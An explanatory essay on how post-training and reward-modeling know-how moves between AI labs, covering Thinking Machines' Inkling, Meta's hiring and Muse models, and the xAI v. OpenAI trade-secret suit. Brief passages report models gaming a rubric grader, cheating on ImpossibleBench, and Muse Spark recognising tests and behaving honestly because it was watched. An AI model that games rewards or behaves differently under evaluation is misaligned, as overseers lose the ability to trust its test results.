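Two AI graders scored each response to questions without a simple right answer. One used a rubric. The developers found that a model could exploit this grader by mentioning every fact the rubric might list, so the other grader searched the web and penalized any claim it could not confirm.

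The company also used another reward to teach the model when to admit ignorance. In a hypothetical scheme, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2 and "I don't know" earns 0. If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) on average, which is more than zero only when p is above two-thirds. A smaller penalty for errors would lead the model to answer when it is less certain, so someone has to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. The company's account explains the idea but omits the exact values, much as the early RLHF papers did.

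Inkling was a respectable first model but not a leading one, as the company acknowledged. These are some of the results on its model card:

| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 63.8% | 71.3% | 89.5% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Pro) | 54.3% | 58.6% | 64.6% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 43.9% | 38.7% | 71.6% |
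| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 79.8% | 76.0% | 72.7% |
| Responding safely to dangerous requests (FORTRESS) | 78.0% | 65.6% | 82.4% |

Inkling did best at following instructions, where good reward design should matter most. It did worse on programming and on factual recall, which depends heavily on a model's size and its training before post-training. These results are consistent with the founders having brought skill in post-training but not OpenAI's computing power or years of accumulated data, though they don't prove that skill was transferred. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 81.4% on the same instruction test without Thinking Machines' founders, and Thinking Machines had chosen to make a broad model for others to customize instead of competing for the highest scores.

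### The returns to OpenAI

By the time Inkling appeared, many of the people who started the company had left. Tulloch went to Meta in late 2025. On January 14, 2026, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, announced that Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz, another early researcher, were returning to OpenAI. At least one more researcher, Lia Guy, followed them that week. By May, 13 of the 42 founding members had left, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*.

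The companies disagreed about how Zoph's employment had ended. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) cites reports that Murati told staff she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Simo told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati two days earlier that he was thinking of leaving, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about him. WIRED's *Inside OpenAI's Raid on Thinking Machines Lab* reports that people at Thinking Machines had also wondered whether he had passed confidential information to competitors. Zoph did not respond to WIRED, and the allegation remains unproven.

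Barret Zoph's second period at OpenAI lasted five months. WinBuzzer's *Barret Zoph Leaves OpenAI Again After Five-Month Return* (2026) dates his exit to June 19 and reports finding no public explanation for it. During those months he worked on sales to businesses, not post-training.

Weng left Thinking Machines in July 2026, around the time of Inkling's release. She wrote that stress and workload had made her ill and that she wanted a more predictable job with a narrower scope. Within days, she was reported to be rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

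A researcher who knows how to train a reward model can do more with that knowledge at a company that has plenty of chips, a large stock of preference data and colleagues who already share the same habits. Computing power probably contributed to these returns. Kahn and Goldman point out that a new laboratory can devote most of its chips to research, because it has few customers to serve, but may be unable to buy enough of them. They do not list OpenAI's data or internal tests among their explanations, so the returns may not show that those resources make post-training experts more valuable.

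Money is at least as good an explanation. A former OpenAI researcher who was in touch with staff at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that people were receiving "insane packages" to return. OpenAI shares also looked safer than shares in a young company, and a possible stock market listing might soon let employees sell them. The researcher said unclear product plans had frustrated some Thinking Machines staff, though the company had recently dealt with this, and suggested that Simo had seen a chance to disrupt its fundraising. If so, the hires helped OpenAI even if they brought back no useful knowledge.

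The destinations of the other leavers give no sign of a special pull toward OpenAI, though the numbers are very small. If familiar data and colleagues were the main attraction, Thinking Machines' staff should have gone back to OpenAI much more often than to other companies, since most of the early recruits had come from there. Meta, which could offer high pay and many chips but not OpenAI's data, had hired five founding members by June 2026, according to Observer. OpenAI had regained at least four by the end of July, counting Weng.

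The specific jobs weaken the case further. Zoph worked in sales, where preference data and reward models were of little use. Weng's new subject does require strong models and a lot of computing power, but she gave health and a narrower role as her reasons for leaving. Metz and Schoenholz may have missed OpenAI's research systems, but both reported to Zoph, who reported to the head of products, not the head of research. Kahn and Goldman thought this might mean all three wanted to build products.

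Colleagues seem to attract people, but a company can't count on keeping those colleagues. When Schwarzer chose Anthropic, a competitor, he said that many of the people he most trusted had gone there in the previous couple of years. When Schulman moved there in 2024, Leike said he was very excited to work with him again. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* says that frequent departures can interrupt research that depends on trust and long collaboration, so a group that has moved together may be especially valuable to its new employer.

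Thinking Machines, like OpenAI before it, kept operating after losing staff. It released Inkling six months after Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz left. Some of the work on Inkling may well have begun before they left, and Schulman, the most experienced post-trainer among the founders, had stayed. Later in 2026, the company was discussing a new investment of at least $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion*.

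## Meta's hiring of rival labs' researchers in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta began hiring researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It made offers to individuals instead of waiting for a team to leave together. It later hired several people from Thinking Machines Lab, though on a much smaller scale. Meta's models improved soon after the 2025 hires, as would be expected if researchers bring post-training skill with them. But Meta already had years of experience with reward models and changed much else at the same time, so the improvement may have had other causes.

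### What Meta already knew

Meta's researchers had already published a long account of their reward models in *Llama 2* (2023), which describes how they trained a chat model that anyone could download. They began with instruction tuning on 27,540 written examples and set aside millions of examples from outside sources, because a smaller and cleaner set worked better. When they compared 180 human-written answers with the model's, the model's were often as good. They concluded that labelers' time was better spent comparing answers than writing them.

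Meta's labelers wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model and chose the better one. They also rated how much better it was on a four-point scale. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons this way, more than eight times as many as Anthropic had described in 2022.

The researchers trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two aims can conflict. For example, instructions for making a bomb may help the person who asked but are unsafe. Each reward model started as a copy of the chat model so that it had the same knowledge. A reward model with less knowledge might have given high scores to invented facts.

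The researchers also added a margin, m, to the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)) )

The margin is larger when the labeler had a strong preference. Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. Adding a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.80, so training keeps pushing the scores apart even though the chosen answer already scores higher. The margin made the helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs whose answers differed clearly.

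| Labeler's preference | Helpfulness model's accuracy | Safety model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

When asked to pick the better answer, GPT-4 was right on about 58% of the same pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers cared most about the clear cases. Accuracy was still rising as they added data.

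New comparisons arrived every week, and Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model on them. At first it used only rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the model trains on that one. Later it added PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI and Anthropic had used. The third version became worse at writing rhymes. Until then, the researchers had trained each version only on answers from the one before, a mistake that could easily have delayed an outsider by weeks. They largely solved the problem by adding the best answers from all earlier versions.

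Meta changed its training method for its next models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company kept a reward model for rejection sampling but followed it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without reward-model scores. The researchers also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing power and gave better results, especially at following instructions. They published their settings and reported that leaving formatting markers out of the loss helped keep training stable.

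### Llama 4 and the reasons for hiring

Meta fell behind its competitors despite its written recipes and years of practice. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models, Maverick and Scout, which drew criticism for their weak results. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave them 18 and 13 points on its index of general ability, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Critics also accused Meta of publishing misleading test scores. An executive who has since left denied that the company had trained its models on test questions, according to Fortune (2026).

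Fortune (2025) also reported that Meta had repeatedly delayed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, had lost important Llama researchers to competitors, and had no reasoning model nine months after OpenAI released its first.

When those researchers left, Meta may have lost skills that its reports did not describe. But the Llama 2 and Llama 3 reports are mostly about training a chat model to give answers that human judges prefer. By 2025 the leading companies were also training reasoning models, so even a team that had kept all its members would have had a lot to learn.

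### The recruits

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, named 11 new researchers and engineers in a June 30, 2025 memo that Fortune printed in full. Most had worked on post-training, reasoning or the data used for either.

| Recruit | From | Reported work there |
|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | Pioneered reinforcement learning on a model's written reasoning; helped create the o-series of reasoning models, which began with o1 |
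| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | Led a post-training group; worked on o1-mini, o3 and o4-mini |
| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | Led post-training for models that handle images and sound; worked on o4-mini |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | Led work on synthetic data; helped create ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o3 |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | Worked on o3, o4-mini and the reasoning system for Operator, an agent |
| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | Led the perception team; helped create o3 and o4-mini |
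| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | Worked on post-training, coding and reasoning for Gemini |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | Led technical work on Gemini's pretraining and on reasoning for Gemini 2.5 |

The other three had worked on image generation, speech and inference (running finished models efficiently). The inference engineer, Joel Pobar, was the only one from Anthropic, so the memo is not evidence that Meta acquired Anthropic's way of training reward models.

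Zuckerberg was introducing these people to his staff and had reason to describe them generously. "Co-creator" can also mean one of many contributors. Other accounts support some of his descriptions, though. Reuters (2025) wrote that Ren had helped lead post-training for OpenAI's most advanced reasoning models, and Fortune (2025) described Zhao as a key researcher on o1. Meta made Zhao chief scientist of the new division that July.

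All six recruits from OpenAI in the table had worked on its o-series, and four of them, Yu, Bi, Zhao and Ren, signed with Meta on the same day, according to Fortune (2025). By August Meta had hired at least 18 researchers from OpenAI. Many of the recruits worked in Meta's new TBD Lab. They could have restored some of OpenAI's division of labor there, so individual skill and team skill cannot be cleanly separated in this case.

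Sam Altman, who was trying to keep his own staff, said that Meta had offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million. *Meet TBD Lab, Meta's Superintelligence SWAT Team*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reported offers of hundreds of millions of dollars and at least two of $1 billion, spread over several years. Meta has disputed some of the reported offers. It also denied that outside offers had prompted it to move nine infrastructure staff to the new division and adjust their pay. Recruits receive the full amount of a multi-year package only if they stay that long. Even accurate figures would indicate what Meta hoped to gain, or to keep from a competitor, rather than how much skill it acquired.

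### Muse Spark

Meta released the division's first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, a little over nine months after the four OpenAI researchers signed. Thinking Machines Lab took 17 months to release Inkling, despite its founders' experience at OpenAI. Meta started with far more chips and an existing staff, which probably explains much of the difference.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that with more reinforcement learning, the model solved a steadily larger share of its training problems, both at the first attempt and at least once in 16 attempts. A fall in the second share would have suggested that the model was settling on too few approaches. Scores also rose on problems it had not seen in training.

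Meta rewarded Muse Spark for correct answers and penalized it for thinking time, much as Thinking Machines later penalized Inkling for each token. On some tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and finally began writing longer solutions again and improved further. Muse Spark used 58 million tokens on Artificial Analysis's full set of tests, compared with 120 million for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 157 million for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used 57 million, so Meta was not the only company that knew how to limit token use.

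Outsiders learned much less from this release than from Llama 2. *Life After Llama* noted that Meta did not disclose the training data, the detailed methods or even the number of parameters. Meta's announcement does not mention a reward model trained on human preferences, so it is unclear how large a part one played. Meta did say that more than 1,000 physicians helped prepare health data, but it could have bought that help without hiring anyone from OpenAI.

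Muse Spark scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It was weaker at office tasks that require an agent, rated 1,427 against GPT-5.4's 1,676. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, it scored 42.5 while its main competitors scored about 76, according to a summary of an article by The Next Web. It led on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult medical questions.

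Some of Meta's other tests are more directly relevant to the quality of the reward. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* includes ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. Muse Spark and GPT-5.4 never cheated, while Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 2.9% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 11.8%. In a test of agents, however, Muse Spark complied with 26% of the harmful requests, compared with 8.2% for Claude and 10.2% for GPT-5.4.

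Muse Spark's good results on cheating may also overstate how well its training worked. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model recognized tests more often than any other model Apollo had studied, and sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being tested. Meta found signs that this awareness had affected the model's behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations.

### Later Muse models

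Meta released new models quickly after that.

| 2026 | Release | How it compared |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Still behind the best Anthropic and OpenAI models on a coding leaderboard |
| August | Muse Glimmer | A small model that anyone can download |
| October 12 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Full scored 56 on Artificial Analysis's index; only Claude Opus 5.5, with 58, scored higher |
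| October 15 | Muse Spark Open | A downloadable model with 816 billion parameters, which Meta called the most capable from the United States |

Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on the same index. Artificial Analysis had probably made its index harder since April, because otherwise GPT-6 Astra would have scored only one point more than Muse Spark. Muse Wonder Full also led on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming projects, with 57.5 against 46.3 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did better than it on command-line work.

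In his memo, Zuckerberg hoped to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". Meta came close to the frontier after fifteen and a half months, as measured by the index.

The Muse Glimmer case shows how hard it is to trace a method to its source. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* says that the model's safety training penalized policy violations and rewarded helpful answers to legitimate requests. OpenAI's rule-based rewards have the same aim, so a recruit might have brought the idea to Meta. Meta could also have taken it from the work OpenAI published in 2024, or from its own practice, since Llama 2, of balancing separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

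### How much the recruits contributed

The improvement from Llama 4 to Muse Spark was large, but much of it may have come from work other than post-training. Meta says its new pretraining methods reached Llama 4 Maverick's level of ability with less than a tenth of the computing power. Rae had led technical work on pretraining at Google, and Zhao had led work on synthetic data at OpenAI. The recruits' most valuable contribution may therefore have had little to do with reward models.

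Meta also bought more computing power. Its capital spending was $28 billion in 2023, and it planned to spend $64 billion to $72 billion in 2025 and $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026. It trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a new data center that draws about a gigawatt.

More computing power can make the same post-training more effective. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares Muse Wonder Full with the smaller Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks Meta had targeted in post-training and tasks it had not. At the same score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted ones. Meta attributes this to its larger, stronger base model. If Meta also improved its post-training between the two models, that could explain part of the gain.

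Alongside the hiring, Meta paid $14.3 billion for nearly half of Scale AI, a supplier of labeled data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the new division. Scale had served most leading developers, so Wang may have known a good deal about what data they ordered. But he was not a veteran researcher, and *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI*, based partly on interviews with current and former staff, describes early research difficulties and internal politics under him.

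Some of Meta's progress would probably have happened without the new hires. DeepSeek published its R1 method three months before Llama 4 came out. Meta's old team could have read it, and adding reasoning would have raised the company's scores whoever did the work.

The fairest comparison would be with a model that the old Llama team built alone, using the same chips and published research. Meta's arrangements make this comparison impossible, because the Llama staff and the recruits were already working together on a new model under Rae in August 2025.

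The recruits probably saved Meta time. Large reinforcement-learning runs often become unstable, and people who had worked on several of OpenAI's reasoning models would have known which warning signs to take seriously. Meta went from having no reasoning model to the fourth-best score on the index in nine months, which is consistent with this. But Meta has published nothing that shows how long its existing staff would have taken without them.

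### The departures of Tulloch and Bansal

Some recruits did not stay long. Andrew Tulloch, who had left Thinking Machines for Meta in late 2025, was leaving Meta by September 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that he had delayed his departure until Meta launched its Muse assistant, but could not establish why he left. Bansal left in November, about 17 months after joining. Axios had reported in the summer that several other prized recruits had already left, some for OpenAI.

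Muse Wonder came out a month after the news about Tulloch, too soon to show whether Meta had absorbed what he knew. His role in TBD Lab is also unclear, so his departure may have no bearing on reward modeling.

Bansal's specialty is clearer, and models whose post-training begins after November 2026 will be a better test. If Meta's models fall behind other companies' models at reasoning while its spending and pretraining keep pace, he probably took knowledge with him that his colleagues had not learned. If they keep up, the result will be harder to interpret, because Zhao, Ren and Lin had also worked on OpenAI's reasoning models and any of them still at Meta could supply the same knowledge.

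A more informative test would be to have a former Llama engineer who had never worked at OpenAI run the reinforcement learning for a new model and see whether they noticed, without help, when the reward had gone wrong. This would resemble the sapphire measurement at Stanford, which a Glasgow physicist repeated with no Russian present. Outsiders are unlikely to see such a test, but they can watch whom Meta hires. If Meta soon makes another very large offer to a rival's specialist in the same subject, it probably did not learn enough from the first specialist.

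## xAI v. OpenAI and what a departing engineer may lawfully take

California employers can't stop their staff from joining a competitor, so Meta could hire OpenAI's researchers as soon as they resigned. But employers can sue over information that a departing employee takes. xAI brought two such suits in 2025, the first against Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on the post-training of its Grok models, and the second against OpenAI, which had offered him a job. By the end, the case against OpenAI largely concerned a talk about reinforcement learning that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him.

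### Skill, secrets and noncompetes

American courts generally treat an employee's skill and experience as the employee's own, even if the employer paid for the training, but a trade secret belongs to the company. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against Li quotes the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the main federal law on trade secrets. Under the Act, almost any business or technical information can qualify as a trade secret if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because others do not generally know it and could not readily discover it by proper means.

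The owner must then show misappropriation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026) lists three forms: acquiring a secret with reason to know that someone got it by improper means, disclosing it without the owner's consent, and using it without the owner's consent. Improper means include theft, misrepresentation and breaking a duty of secrecy.

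In reward modeling, the line between skill and secrets would probably fall roughly like this:

| What an engineer might bring to a new job | Probable status |
|---|---|
| The Bradley-Terry formula, PPO and other published methods | Free to use, since anyone can look them up |
| A sense of when a rising reward score is misleading | General skill, free to use |
| A memory that a certain mix of data ruined an unreleased model | Disputable, because information can be a trade secret even if nobody wrote it down |
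| Training code, preference data or labeler instructions copied to a personal account | Probably trade secrets, if the company protected them |

Memories of failed experiments are the hardest case, because an engineer cannot forget them on request and may avoid repeating a mistake without thinking about where they learned to avoid it.

xAI's employment contract claims much more than the files. Its definition of confidential information includes "know-how" and techniques, along with any other non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. Such terms can cover information that is not a trade secret, as company policies also can: OpenAI cited its rules on sensitive information when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. But a company cannot turn general skill into a trade secret by listing it in a contract.

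Employers in many places avoid these distinctions with a noncompete agreement, which bars an employee from working for competitors for some time after leaving. Most American states enforce one if its duration and geographical reach are reasonable, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's guide, *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). But in California, *Section 16600* (2024) of the Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions.

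The state's supreme court applied that rule to employees' noncompetes in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* in 2008. Legislators later wrote the decision into the code, as At the Lectern's *Legislature codifies Supreme Court opinion on noncompete agreements* (2023) describes. They also added *Section 16600.5* (2023) to the California Business and Professions Code. It makes void contracts unenforceable no matter where or when the parties signed them.

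California also rejects the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, under which a company can argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a sufficiently similar job, even if nothing has leaked yet. In the leading California decision, *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), the court reasoned that the doctrine would turn ordinary employment agreements into noncompetes, which state policy forbids. The trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler discusses the case in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*.

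An engineer who has chosen a KL penalty for post-training at one company will draw on that experience when choosing one at the next. Under the inevitable disclosure doctrine, that overlap might be enough to keep the engineer out of the new job. But the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act requires a judge who sets conditions on someone's new job to rely on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows".

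### The suit against Xuechen Li

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers, helped develop and train Grok, and had access to all of the company's technology. xAI sued him on August 28, 2025, for trade secret misappropriation, breach of contract, fraud and unlawful access to data.

According to xAI, Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on July 25, the same day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He resigned three days later. On August 1, his last day, he certified in writing that he had returned all company documents. xAI says it discovered the copying ten days later, in a routine review of security logs.

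xAI also says that Li admitted in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present, that he had taken its files and tried to hide it by deleting logs and renaming the files. Li denies wrongdoing. The case against him was still active when The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026) appeared that June, so the alleged admission should not be mistaken for a court's finding.

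In its complaint, xAI said the files could save OpenAI or another competitor billions of dollars and years of engineering, and called them "cutting-edge AI technologies" with better features than ChatGPT's. xAI had an obvious interest in a large estimate. Its vague description of the files does not separate training methods from the rest of Grok's technology, so the estimate does not show what post-training know-how alone would be worth.

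Judge Rita Lin granted xAI a temporary restraining order on September 2. Li's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the judge would issue one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's information. Until xAI confirmed the deletion, he could not hold any generative-AI role at OpenAI or another competitor, or discuss generative AI with their staff.

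Lin based the order on the confidentiality agreement that Li had signed, and the work ban would lift once xAI confirmed that he no longer held its information. He would still have owed xAI confidentiality after that, but he could have worked on a competitor's post-training using what he had learned about the craft. However, OpenAI withdrew its offer because of the dispute, and he never worked there.

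According to Beck Reed Riden's description of Li's court filings, FBI agents searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued and told him that he was the subject of an investigation into trade-secret theft. He then invoked his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination in response to many of xAI's questions. Lin ruled that he must appear for questioning but could refuse to answer individual questions. His silence made it harder to establish whether the files had gone beyond his own accounts.

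### Eight departures and the first dismissal

xAI sued OpenAI on September 24, 2025. It alleged that OpenAI had hired at least eight of its employees in a "hiring spree" to get at its secrets, and had enticed Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, to steal code, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025) reported. In its formal answer, OpenAI (2025) denied improperly encouraging xAI's staff to leave. Its law firm, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), asked Lin to dismiss the case on the ground that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received or used any of the supposed secrets.

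A judge considering such a motion assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true, then decides whether they plausibly show that the defendant broke the law. Lin therefore made no finding about whether anyone had taken xAI's files. She considered what xAI had alleged against OpenAI itself, and gave her provisional answer on January 30, 2026, before the hearing.

| Former xAI employee | Allegation | Lin's provisional view |
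|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li | Downloaded source code while OpenAI was recruiting him, and disclosed secrets in an interview presentation | Nothing suggested that OpenAI encouraged the download or knew that the presentation contained secrets, and he never worked there |
| Jimmy Fraiture | Copied source code and a video of Musk to a personal device, a day after accepting OpenAI's offer | Nothing showed that he used them after starting at OpenAI about a month later |
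| A finance executive | Reacted with hostility when xAI asked him to sign a certificate on leaving | People can be hostile to a former employer for many reasons |
| Two employees | Kept work chats and shared information from them with a third party | Nothing showed that the information was a trade secret or that they shared it for OpenAI's benefit |
| One employee | Tried to reach xAI information | He did not succeed |
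| Two employees | No specific act | There was nothing to assess |

xAI also pointed to contacts between Li and an OpenAI recruiter, who used the encrypted messaging app Signal and sent him a link to cloud storage. At around the time of one download, the recruiter had replied "nw!" to an unknown message from him. Lin did not think this made it plausible that OpenAI had encouraged theft. OpenAI's explanation for the link was that it led to a packet about employee benefits, according to Tishler, who also reports its statement that Fraiture deleted the files before he joined.

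An employer can be liable for what its staff do with stolen secrets, even if it forbids them to do it, but only if the employee uses the secrets as part of the new job and at least partly for the employer's benefit. Without that requirement, Lin wrote, a company would risk liability whenever a recruit had secretly taken something when leaving their previous job, which she called "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession."

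The judge dismissed the suit on February 24. Courthouse News reported that she wrote xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees" but had no plausible claim against OpenAI, the only defendant. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as saying that xAI had merely pointed to eight people who left for OpenAI at around the same time, and in trade-secret law a group move is not by itself evidence of theft.

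Tishler noticed that the restraining order xAI won early on against Li had weakened its case against OpenAI. The order had kept Li out of OpenAI's offices, so xAI could not argue that he had used xAI's secrets there.

### The interview presentation

Lin gave xAI until March 17 to revise its complaint, and the new version focused on Li's knowledge of post-training. xAI alleged that OpenAI had singled him out as a senior engineer responsible for the reinforcement learning and post-training of Grok 4, "areas in which OpenAI was lagging". Grok 4 had come out in July 2025, and xAI said that OpenAI's ChatGPT update could not compete with it on complex reasoning. Lin did not decide whether OpenAI was behind.

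According to xAI, Li described his post-training work to OpenAI's head of research, who wanted to find the best role for him. OpenAI also arranged for him to meet leaders of its post-training and reinforcement-learning teams, and asked him to present a past project to engineers in those fields. xAI said that his slides contained:

- details of its training recipes and checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training)
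- the sources of problems in post-training
- its experience with different recipes, and which gave the best results
- details of how it trained the model's behavior
- problems it had found in its own training

Apart from the checkpoints, most of this is material that published papers tend to omit. A list of failed recipes could save another team months and would be useful even to a company with different data and software. If xAI described them correctly, the slides would have codified some of Li's experience in a form that other specialists could understand in one meeting.

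Lin dismissed the case again on June 15, this time for good. Her *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, issued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, first considered the claim that OpenAI had induced Li to give up secrets. Lin reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about previous work, and that asking someone to present the technical side of a project is not asking for "proprietary methods". xAI had given no reason why someone could not discuss reinforcement learning without revealing secrets. If the question alone amounted to inducement, employers could be sued whenever they asked about a candidate's experience.

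xAI replied that OpenAI should have recognized the secrets once it heard them, and that its continued interest in Li therefore encouraged him. Lin found too little to support this. xAI had not filed the slides with its complaint, had not alleged that Li actually displayed them, and had not made clear how detailed they were. One of its own engineers had confirmed that they contained trade secrets, but an OpenAI engineer would not necessarily have known that.

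The first slide was labeled "confidential material". This could help xAI only if Li had shown the slide or read the label aloud. His listeners would then have had to take the label to refer to xAI's information, although Li had also promised OpenAI to keep his recruitment confidential, and to realize that the information was a trade secret and not just an internal company matter. Lin thought each step had an obvious innocent alternative that xAI had not ruled out. She contrasted this with an earlier case in which the biotechnology company Genentech accused a competitor of receiving a report marked with Genentech's name and "Internal Only".

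Li's refusal to answer questions did not help xAI either, because even if a court inferred from his silence that he had disclosed secrets, this would not show what OpenAI knew. Lin added that xAI would have lost even if OpenAI had recognized the secrets, because the complaint described only passive receipt. To "acquire" a secret under the Act, a company has to do something to get it.

The ruling leaves open whether OpenAI learned something useful from the presentation. Like visits between the laser laboratories Collins studied, a technical interview brings together people who know enough to ask the right questions. A company that interviews ten of a competitor's engineers and hires one may also learn from the other nine, which a count of staff moves would miss.

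xAI's case would have been stronger if it had alleged that OpenAI asked for particular confidential materials. Apple made a similar allegation in its July 10, 2026 suit against OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI's hardware chief had told Apple staff to bring designs and prototypes to interviews, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

xAI gave notice of an appeal on July 13, MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. The same day, OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal expenses. It argued that xAI had sued in bad faith to discourage people from joining it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). Losing a case is not enough to justify such an award.

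### Proving use inside a trained model

Lin did not address whether OpenAI had put xAI's methods into a model. Tishler thinks this might have been even harder to prove. When a salesperson takes a customer list, the old employer can see a competitor calling its customers. Copied software may contain the same unusual bugs as the original, and such bugs were part of the evidence in Autodesk's 2015 case against another maker of design software.

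A post-training recipe seldom leaves an obvious trace in the model. Training adjusts billions of parameters, and their final values do not record the decisions behind them. Suppose a stolen document describes how a certain reward makes answers too long, and the new employer's next model gives short ones. The same model could result whether the engineers used the document, read about the problem in a published paper, or noticed it themselves.

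Tishler emphasizes that even the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic admit they do not fully understand how their models work. But the companies' records may matter more, because someone who used a stolen recipe would probably leave evidence in training code, experiment logs or messages to colleagues, which experts could read without understanding the finished model. A company normally gets its opponent's records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must produce evidence. xAI's case ended before it could obtain such records from OpenAI.

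xAI had tried to get around the problem by asking for a six-month pause, during which it hoped to gather evidence from other litigation. Lin refused in March 2026 because it should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). This protects companies from having to open their records on the strength of a suspicion. It also means that careful misuse of a training method may never come to light.

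Courts can sometimes infer from a competitor's rapid progress that it used another company's trade secrets. The self-driving car company WeRide accused its former chief executive and its former head of hardware technology of taking source code to a new company, AllRide. AllRide demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after the hardware head left WeRide. WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed those abilities independently in that time, according to Beck Reed Riden's account of the 2019 decision.

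AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front center of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put it elsewhere. The expert said that WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar in that position. Together, AllRide's fast progress and the radar's position were enough for the court to grant a preliminary injunction, which restrains a defendant while a case continues.

An AI company would find this argument difficult to repeat. A new model may reason much better because of published research, more chips or experienced recruits who took no files. Meta's Muse Spark, for example, may have benefited from all three. An expert would have to separate these causes and say how long the work should have taken without the secret. AllRide's ten weeks were suspicious partly because the company was new, whereas OpenAI already had years of experience with reinforcement learning when it interviewed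 Li.

Use of disputed information may be easier to prove when software keeps drawing on it. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) describes *Capconvert v. Brown*, a July 2026 case in which a former employee and his new company kept running AI agents despite a restraining order. The agents had been developed with the old employer's information or still had access to it, and a judge found that running them violated the order. The case helps a company that can connect a particular system to its files, but it is little help against an engineer who remembers that a certain reward went wrong.

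### Restrictions elsewhere

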